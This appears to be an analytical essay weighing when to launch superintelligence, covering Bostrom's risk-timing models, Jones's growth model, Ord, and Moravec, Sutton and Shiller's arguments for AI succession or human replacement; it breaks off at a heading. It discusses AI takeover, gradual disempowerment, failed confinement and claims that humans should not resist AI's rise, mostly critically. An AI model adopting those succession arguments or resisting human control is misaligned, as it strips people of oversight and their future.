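Suppose that people now alive can expect *L*₀ more years on average without superintelligence and *L*₁ more after a successful launch, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching now gives an average of (1 − *x*)*L*₁ years. This is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

With 40 years against 1,000, the break-even risk is 96%. With 40 against 80, it is 50%.

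Bostrom uses 40 years of remaining life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The first figure is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. For the second, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is then 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

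In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he meant only that average life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. At 97%, the average would be 42 years even though everyone dies immediately in 97 cases out of 100, because people live 1,400 years in the other three.

### What a year of waiting costs

People can also launch later, when the machines may be safer. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Launching today gives each person an 80% chance of a very long life. If the launch is a year away, she first has to survive the year, so her chance is 0.99 times the new chance of success. This is more than 80% if the risk has fallen below about 19.2%. A year's delay therefore pays if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. (This ignores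 the ordinary year she lives in the meantime, which adds little by comparison.)

Bostrom's model works in the same way. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Faster safety progress lowers this threshold, because each year of waiting buys more. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the threshold is about 69% if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, 19% if it removes 10%, and 3% if it removes half. These are some of the resulting delays:

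| Risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.)

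Surprisingly, launching immediately is the best choice in Bostrom's model at a 50% risk when safety improves by 1% a year. A year's research would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, and on his assumptions 2.5% of people would die during the year. When research reduces the risk this slowly, waiting is expected to lose more lives than it saves.

However, that 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it from a 40-year life expectancy by spreading the risk of death evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as her grandmother. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but the harm of a short delay depends on how many people die during it. If we use 1% in his formula, to allow for the present population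 growing older, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is more than eight years instead of eight months. Other dangers that Bostrom mentions, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would shorten it again, but the simple model still greatly exaggerates how urgent a launch is.

### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. People might care less about years that are further away, so Bostrom discounts them, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today, and the break-even risk for launching now or never falls from 97% to about 44%. Life after a successful launch might also be better, not just longer, so he tries making it twice as good. Finally, extra years might be worth less to someone who already has many. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their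 remaining life or die on the spot, so he uses a measure from health economics that gives each additional year slightly less value.

Two cases show how much this matters:

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, a tenth removed yearly | Risk 50%, a hundredth removed yearly |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | none |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | none | none |
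| The same, with extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes shift the recommendations, but that waits should still usually be modest. That holds if safety improves quickly. When research halves the risk every year, the best delay for a 20% risk is about two or three years whichever assumptions we choose. But when research is slow, the best delay in the second column ranges from none to a generation, depending on the assumptions. Nobody knows how large the risk is or how fast it is falling, so we cannot yet use the model to decide how long to wait.

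### A pause at the last stage

A more detailed version separates the time before AGI is created from the time between its creation and release. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can study AGI itself and perhaps use it in their research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for almost four months, then at 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. The first two periods would cut a 20% risk to about 10%.

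For this reason, Bostrom recommends a short pause at the end and argues that developers should often speed up the earlier stage if they can. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and release it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

He gives sensible reasons to expect the burst but no measurements of it. The model also assumes that a machine can't harm anyone while it is being studied before launch. Chalmers doubted that people could keep a superintelligent system confined for long, and if he was right, the pause would also be dangerous.

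Bostrom would also let test results decide when to launch. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a series of failures is a clear warning. In one scenario, testing postpones the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI exists and reduces the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

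Companies may not be able to follow Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and then pause. The leading developer could pause without any new law, but Bostrom says any lead is only a matter of months. Companies therefore have every reason to build quickly but little opportunity to pause. If they skipped the pause, they would take the whole 20% risk.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. It might come too early and use up people's patience, or exempt the armed forces and so move the work to them. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, which would make progress explosive once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. One critic replied that several items on the list describe failed pauses, and that this is a reason to design a better one. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular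 policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Who should want it sooner

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 65%. Someone with sixty years left, facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, should want to wait about four years. People with miserable lives also have less to lose, and Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

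Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. If so, society should launch earlier than the averages suggest, though this depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom prefers to compare either the years people have left or the total length of their lives, and both methods mostly favour an earlier launch. Another view is that the young should come first because the old have already had their share of life. To test this view, Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they get a treatment, when there is only one dose. It seems wrong to him that the younger child has the stronger claim merely because she has lived for less time.

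This argument holds only if the poor and the sick would share in the success, but Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits would be distributed among countries and social groups. A person with an incurable disease has good reason to gamble on a cure only if she could get it.

### Jones on wealth and survival

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, approaches the problem from economic growth. He began with a rough calculation whose result surprised him, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines a planner who decides how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but carries the same risk of human extinction every year. The planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth.

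To simplify with round numbers, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then gains them 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so they should carry on. But as people get richer, another 10% matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

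How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, known as the curvature of utility. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is about a third. If each doubling instead adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner stops the same AI, with the same danger, after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%.

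With the second kind of utility, wellbeing also has a ceiling. In this example, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better, so the largest one-off risk worth taking for it is one in seven, or about 14%. But if AI doubled the length of people's lives without making them richer, they could accept a risk of 50%, because an additional healthy year can be as good as the last one, while a tenth car adds little for someone who already has nine. Jones similarly finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

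Jones's result considerably narrows the case for the gamble. Wealth alone is a weak reason to risk people's lives on superintelligence, at least if they are already comfortable, so the case has to rest on longer lives or some other very large improvement.

Results of this kind are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses during which AI becomes safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version recommended pausing in cases where it would have been best. Jones has moved on to the related question of how much society should spend on reducing the risk, which he lists among his recent work in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

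### Whether success would bring very long lives

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people upload their minds. The figure is conservative about medicine, but people could live that long on average only if society remained safe and willing to look after them for many centuries. If a 1% yearly risk of a fatal collapse remained after the launch, average life expectancy would be about 93 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 57%.

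Someone who doubts that ageing can be cured need not reject the gamble, though. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of 1,400 years and otherwise expects 60. Her average is 194 years, and her break-even risk is still 79%. But almost three quarters of that average comes from the 10% chance, so a cautious person may reasonably refuse to stake her life on it.

The benefits might also go to very few people. One critic supposed that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the treatment. The population's average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

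Bostrom accepts that medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and that people would then lose less by waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. He also models a sudden drop in mortality to the rate he expects after a successful launch. In the scenario where AGI is five years off and the initial risk is 80%, this drop lengthens the best pause from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years with a lower discount rate.

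His critics complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. They also asked why he ignores cryonics, the freezing of people who die in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that cryonics and better medicine would both be good ways to make a longer wait attractive, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and work on ageing has been slow. He added that weaker AI might speed up the medicine, which he considers another reason to delay any pause. This point also supports those who would build AI for medicine but stop short of machines that design their own successors.

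### Whether more years keep their value

Bostrom rejects the view that seventy or so good years are enough. He argues that people are tired of life at eighty because they are ill, lonely and losing their abilities, and that the medicine he imagines would end most of that. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

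The study shows that old people value their lives more than others assume, but nobody has lived long enough to test whether a person would value her nine-hundredth year as much as her fortieth. A person can also be more cautious than Bostrom's models without accepting the full-cup view. If she thinks that no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the 40 years she expects, her break-even risk is 50%, whether success would bring 200 years or 200,000.

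### Gambling with other people's lives

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides only about her own operation, whereas a launch would impose its risks on everybody, including people who had refused them. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a village want a dangerous treatment that works only if everyone takes it. The treatment might raise the village's average life expectancy, but most of us would not think this entitled the 60 to force it on the other 40.

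Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, raised this objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said the paper leaves out the patient's preferences and has a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that a doctor can analyse the risks to help a patient choose, and that analysing the options is useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation alone cannot justify a launch, because somebody would still need the right to impose it.

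If the 40 villagers prevent the treatment, some of the 60 will die when it might have saved them. But there is usually a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Another critic illustrated this with one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk of catastrophe to be read as the share of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would approve of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives, but on that reading the simplest model makes it as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

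Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were identical, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. He is probably right about both. But if the difference between killing and letting die counts against the lottery, it also counts against the launch, because a developer whose machine killed everyone would be responsible for killing them, while one who waited would be letting some people die of old age. Anyone who takes this difference seriously should demand a much lower risk than the break-even figure.

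### Purpose and influence after success

Bostrom usually assumes that life after a successful launch would be at least as good as life now. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* examines a reason for doubt. In what he calls a "solved world", machines could do everything better than people, so people would lose their jobs and many of their reasons for doing things outside work. There would be little reason to exercise if a pill kept you fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into your head. Even some of the work of raising children might be better left to robots.

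He is still hopeful, because people could enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take your place. This answer is plausible for people who already live for friendship, art or play, but less comforting for a nurse or a scientist who finds meaning in being needed, which an artificial goal may not replace.

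If life after the launch were only half as good as now, a 94% risk would still be worth taking in the simplest model, because that life would last 1,400 years. With a 3% discount rate, no risk would be worth taking, because the distant years would count for too little to make up for the loss.

People might also lose control of their lives after a launch that went well. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any machine trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines filled these roles, a state that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs. Companies could lobby for rules that suited their machines, and machine-made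 media could weaken public resistance. Each change would make the next easier, until people could no longer reverse them.

Nobody has shown that the mechanism the paper describes would fully play out, and laws or widely shared ownership of AI might prevent it. But Bostrom's models leave out this possibility, because they have only two outcomes, immediate death for everyone or a long life. A machine could pass every safety test, do what its owners asked and still leave most people dependent on the goodwill of whoever controlled it.

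One of Bostrom's critics thought it increasingly likely that powerful people would align AI with their own wishes and rule everyone else forever. Others in the discussion replied that machines would remove the economic motive for servitude, and that even selfish rulers might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. But if some outcomes are worse than death, a break-even risk of death is too simple a measure. For example, if an outcome is as bad as success would be good, each percentage point of its probability cancels one percentage point of the chance of success.

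### What existing people care about

Kulveit's other complaint was that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and perhaps they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. He added that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction, which he has not written.

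Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further, calling it "deeply sociopathic" to be indifferent to whether humanity continues. He pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also thought the paper presents its conclusions as if they held from every moral standpoint. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted in February, does limit them to a person-affecting stance, but it opens with the unqualified claim that superintelligence is like surgery.

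Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He also argued that voters and governments put far more weight on people now alive than on those who might live in distant millennia. Habryka agreed that voters and governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring whether any future people exist.

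Even a small concern for future generations favors a much longer wait. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives existing people the longest average life, 1,120 years, when they launch after eight months. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait eleven years, which reduces the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

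## Future generations and successors to humanity

Waiting eleven years instead of eight months is a compromise between people now alive and those who might come later. Total utilitarians would wait far longer. They think the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, and they give a possible life in a million years the same weight as a life now. This gives them a strong reason not to hurry, even though they would consider an intelligence explosion almost unimaginably valuable if it let humanity or its machines settle other star systems.

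### The cost of a second's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying its use of the stars' energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If simulated brains have experiences, one star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

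For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gives a lower figure based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay. Demographers estimate that a little under 120 billion people have ever been born, so bringing settlement forward by one second would create more than eighty times as many people as have lived so far.

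Bostrom concluded that rushing to settle other galaxies would be a mistake, and he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He reasoned that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled galaxies would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of their value. Raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

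We can apply this to Bostrom's 2026 model, again with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future should wait as long as another year lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion. That takes 160 years, and by then the risk is about one in a hundred million. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, the wait would be more than 1,400 years. (Both figures suppose that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime.)

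Anyone who wants a singularity for the sake of the trillions who might live after it therefore has a reason for patience. This holds even if those people would be happier or more numerous than Bostrom supposed, because that would raise the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. If their civilisation would last longer, the case for caution is stronger. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers use the title of Bostrom's paper to mean the loss from extinction, although he coined the phrase for the loss from delay.

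### When bringing progress forward does lasting good

How much harm a delay does depends on what brings humanity to an end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a burst of effort that puts everything, including science, wealth and moral norms, a year ahead. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun burns out, it skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the quality of life it has reached by the end. If the end also comes a year earlier, because some invention kills everyone soon after its discovery, humanity skips a year and gains nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

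Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, puts this into symbols. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*₁ the value of a year at the end, and δ*t* the number of years by which progress advances. The gain is roughly

(*v*₁ − *v*₀)δ*t* if the end date stays fixed, and

−*v*₀δ*t* if the end date moves too.

If a year is worth 1 now and 50 at humanity's end, advancing progress by one year gains 49 when the end date is fixed and loses 1 when the end also comes a year sooner. An intelligence explosion that killed everyone would come sooner if all progress did, so on this model hurrying towards it would only lose us time. Ord does not claim to know how humanity will end, and he says he is not arguing against progress.

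Neither formula includes the length of the future, so a one-year advance is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. The value of preventing extinction, however, grows with every year that would have followed. Ord therefore agrees with Bostrom that preventing extinction takes priority over speeding up progress, but his argument doesn't depend on how many stars humanity could settle.

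He also points out that people in at least five parts of the world invented agriculture independently, so the first farmers probably only hastened something that would have happened anyway. If an intelligence explosion is also inevitable, whoever starts it can take credit only for making it happen earlier, because the astronomical value of what follows would have existed without them. Inevitability therefore greatly reduces the good that a developer can do by hurrying, but it does not reduce the harm of launching a machine that kills everyone when a later one would have been safe.

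These conclusions depend on caring about people no matter when they live. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life today, and hardly anything beyond the next few centuries matters. Ord accepts that economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and later generations may be richer and need it less. Neither is a reason to discount wellbeing itself. He adds that people in experiments are roughly indifferent to when benefits to others occur.

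### What waiting keeps open

The calculations above treat the risk as a known number. If people expect to learn more about it, waiting has a further advantage. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out that anyone deciding whether to develop wild land should value being able to decide later, since land left wild can still be built on next year, but developed land cannot be restored. People who wait to launch a superintelligence can likewise reconsider every year, while launching one that nobody can control is at least as final as developing the land.

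Suppose that launching a superintelligence is equally likely to bring success, worth 100, or extinction, worth 0, and that a future without superintelligence is worth 60. Launching now is worth 50 on average, so anyone who had to make a permanent decision today should choose never to launch. But if research will show which result to expect, people can wait and launch only if they expect success, which is worth 80 on average (an equal chance of 100 or 60).

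Waiting can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. If its verdict is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 70, compared with 60 for refusing for ever. If it is right only 60% of the time, waiting is also worth 60, because even a favourable verdict would not make launching the better choice. Waiting therefore adds value only if people could learn something that would change their decision and could still act on it. A company's pause does not keep humanity's options open if its rivals finish the machine in the meantime.

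People are uncertain about values as well as facts. If a singularity were delayed, they might use the time to work out whether machines can suffer, or what they would want from a very long future. Starting one would commit everyone to whatever its designers believed about these questions at the time.

### When a pause stops being worthwhile

Another disaster could destroy humanity before a superintelligence is launched. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year, and a successful superintelligence would prevent such disasters. The total utilitarian's best wait then falls from 160 years to about 29, by which time the risk from a launch is just under 1%. Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice* imply a similar yearly risk from other disasters, since he gave dangers other than AI a little under a 10% chance over the next century.

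Some economists argue that speed can be safer. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. In their model, richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth may get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. Ord similarly allows that an advance may do good, even if it moves humanity's end date, when it avoids some of the danger in the years it skips. But this is a better argument for general prosperity than for an early intelligence explosion, which may be the most dangerous part of the period. Ord suggests that people might advance some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, and perhaps delay others.

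A pause might also never end. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential, so a total utilitarian should fear a permanent ban almost as much as extinction. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of the pause becoming permanent, the best wait in the same example would be about eight years.

That chance is probably too high, because "permanently" is a strong condition. A ban that lasted ten thousand years and then collapsed would take up only one part in a hundred thousand of a billion-year future. No technological ban has come close to lasting that long, and anyone who argues that bans always fail eventually can hardly also worry that this one will last forever. The more realistic dangers are that a government never gives up the machines and surveillance it uses to enforce the ban, or that a collapse occurs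 from which people cannot recover. Giving no single body that kind of control could reduce the first danger, but it would also make the pause easier to evade.

### Heirs who are not human

Most of the lives in Bostrom's larger figure would be simulated, and on the total view lives need not be human to count. In 2003 he described extinction in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include our machines. If machines replaced humanity and then filled the galaxies with happy lives of their own, a total utilitarian might judge the outcome a success despite its terrible beginning. Chalmers allowed that replacement might be objectively good on some views.

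The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed a gentler form of this. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth). He saw each person as the product of two inheritances, genes and culture. Our genes usually survive us in our relatives, but much of what we have learned dies with us. Machines that could maintain and improve themselves would pass culture from one generation to the next without human bodies. He thought that if culture is what we value most in ourselves, much of what matters about us would survive.

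In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called such machines "children of our minds" and predicted that we would want them to outdistance us. According to Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec considered this future both inevitable and desirable. The comparison with children explains why someone might be glad to see machines surpass us, but not why anyone should be glad to disappear. Parents who hope their children will do better than they did don't usually expect to be displaced by them. Parents also have good reason to think their children will be able to enjoy their success, and we may not have the same reason to think so of machines.

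People could survive for a time alongside their successors. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described a "long, comfortable retirement" in which governments tax robot industries and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. People would keep the vote and deny it to robots. He had few qualms about this "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role, whereas enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination. But he also expected companies to need legal limits built into their software, and robots to police other robots that went wrong. The retirement would last only as long as these safeguards worked on minds far more capable than the voters' own.

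### Sutton's two claims

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found the field of machines that learn by trial and error. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that humans should not resist their rise.

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

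The lack of a single world view shows at most that no country or company can prevent succession alone. People who don't share a philosophy can still agree to stop, as they did over recombinant DNA and germ weapons. It is also uncertain that greater intelligence leads to power. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are cleverer, but the cleverest people seldom run governments or own the largest companies, because laws, votes and inheritance matter too. Moravec's retired voters, though less intelligent than the machines, keep control for a time. Sutton may well be right about the long run, but his premises don't establish that succession is inevitable.

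Even if the four steps did support their conclusion, they would not show that succession is good. Sutton acknowledges this in the interview, saying that succession might bring good or bad outcomes. Patel accepted all four steps and still worried about who the successors would be, which is consistent.

In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) links AI's inevitability more closely to its desirability. Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that if we see it that way, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But nobody feels proud that the Sun will swell and make the Earth uninhabitable, though this is also an inevitable and large step in the development of our part of the universe.

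He gives Patel better reasons to welcome succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and designing intelligence would be the great success of that effort. He also places it among four stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now designs beings instead of copying itself without understanding how. He thinks the present world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

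But scientists could achieve that understanding without handing power to what they had built, just as they learned how smallpox spreads without wanting it to spread. The four stages show that something very large is happening, but large changes can be for the worse. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs also began a new stage of life. On openness to change, Patel replied that a Russian in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what the revolutionaries would do. He also pointed out that calling the successors our offspring would not settle the matter, since the Nazis were human too and we would worry about giving a future generation of them power.

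Sutton answered that most people have never had much control over atom bombs or governments, and that humans should not feel entitled to have the future go their way because they were here first. He thought people who try to impose their vision of the future on everyone end up in conflict. Patel suggested treating machines as good parents treat children, teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their careers. Sutton was sympathetic. He asked whether any values are universal, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

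Sutton's last remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. A change is voluntary only if those it affects can refuse it, so anyone who wants voluntary succession has a reason to keep refusal possible. If succession is inevitable, no one will have the choice that he says is important.

### Shiller's case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the Earth's resources can support artificial creatures with much better lives. Shiller does not claim that this replacement is bound to happen. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally important trait they choose, including love, joy and creativity, and leave out human vices and weaknesses such as cruelty and ageing.

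In his proposal, each generation would have fewer natural children than the one before, and the last humans would live comfortably among their artificial descendants. He does not propose killing anyone or forcing the change on people who oppose it, and people who wanted children could still have them. He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species, but leaves open whether it would be a duty.

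Shiller's argument starts from a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by badly damaging the climate. But our choices also affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people who suffer in a hotter world might never have existed if we had acted differently, so we cannot say that we made them worse off. Shiller infers that we acted wrongly by choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more. If so, we should also choose the better future when we could have it with little sacrifice, and he thinks the better future contains machines instead of people.

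One can resist this step by holding that we owe future people decent lives, not the best possible ones. A couple who can give a child a good upbringing do nothing wrong by having her, even if another couple's child would be happier. Shiller argues against those who care only about avoiding harm that nearly every large policy will make some future lives worse and others better, so they would have to oppose almost all such policies unless benefits can make up for harms. But someone who thinks we owe future people only decent lives can accept that benefits count and still deny that we must keep increasing them until no humans are left.

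If applied consistently, the reasoning would also cover human communities. If one community's children could expect much happier lives than another's, and both communities needed the same land, it would seem to imply that the less happy community should gradually stop having children. Most people would reject this and say we should help that community. Shiller considers a parallel proposal for humanity, curing our defects instead of replacing us, but he expects this to be harder than designing new minds, and humans would still need farmland.

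The end of humanity could also be a serious loss to people alive now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels, would seem pointless if we knew that no one would come after us. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that human-like lives continuing after our deaths would help give our own lives meaning, and that artificial offspring could supply them. This would comfort a mathematician who wants someone to finish her proof more than it would comfort a parent who wants grandchildren. Danaher's argument also supports creating successors, but not human extinction.

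### Whether the successors would feel anything

These defences depend on the successors having experiences. If the machines acted like happy people but felt nothing, replacing humanity with them would destroy everything a utilitarian cares about. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called such a world "a Disneyland without children".

Moravec expected machines' awareness to develop into consciousness like ours. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) is confident that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Shiller reasons that if artificial neurons can do the work of natural ones, a machine could behave as we do through similar processes, which is the kind of evidence that persuades us that animals are conscious. But he admits that doubting whether we could ever know if a machine is conscious is "a very reasonable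 stance".

He replies that people who doubt that the machines would be conscious haven't settled the moral question, since they might learn more about minds and have to reconsider. This is true, but doubt about the facts is enough reason to refuse an irreversible act. Suppose machine lives would be ten times as good as the human lives they replaced, and there is an 80% chance that the machines are conscious. On average, replacement would multiply the value of the Earth's population by eight, but it would also carry a 20% chance of permanently ending all human-like experience.

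People could avoid that gamble by creating the machines and continuing to live alongside them. Shiller already allows for small human communities for the sake of diversity, and at the scale Bostrom considers, those communities could be very large. Ten billion people could live around a single star, and setting one aside would use only one of the ten trillion stars in the supercluster. Shiller's case for extinction is therefore strongest if humans and machines must compete for one planet. If the machines can reach the stars, humanity could keep the Earth as insurance and the machines would lose almost nothing.

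### What competition would select

Conscious successors might still live badly or treat others badly. Shiller's assumption that engineers could leave out human vices applies only to the first machines. Hutter expects those machines' descendants to compete for computing power. Whatever goals the first designers chose, the descendants that want resources will tend to get more of them and make more copies of themselves. Eventually, most of the population would be minds that seek resources and limit their hostility only when it suits them. Hutter thinks such a world would be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants, and that the winners would enjoy the struggle while the losers would hate it.

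Sutton's last step raises the same worry. If the most intelligent beings take over because they are good at gaining resources and power, the process rewards that ability, and kindness would survive only where it helped them do so. Skill at gaining power is a poor guide to character, since several of the worst people have had a great deal of it and some of the people we most admire lack it.

Sutton answers that cooperation does help. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports him saying that humans and AI could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", without any common purpose. Hutter lends this some support, noting that countries have largely replaced war with trade because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. But countries trade because each has something the other wants. Machines that did everything better than people might keep cooperating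 with one another for this reason but have nothing to gain from us.

### Valuing a way of life because it is ours

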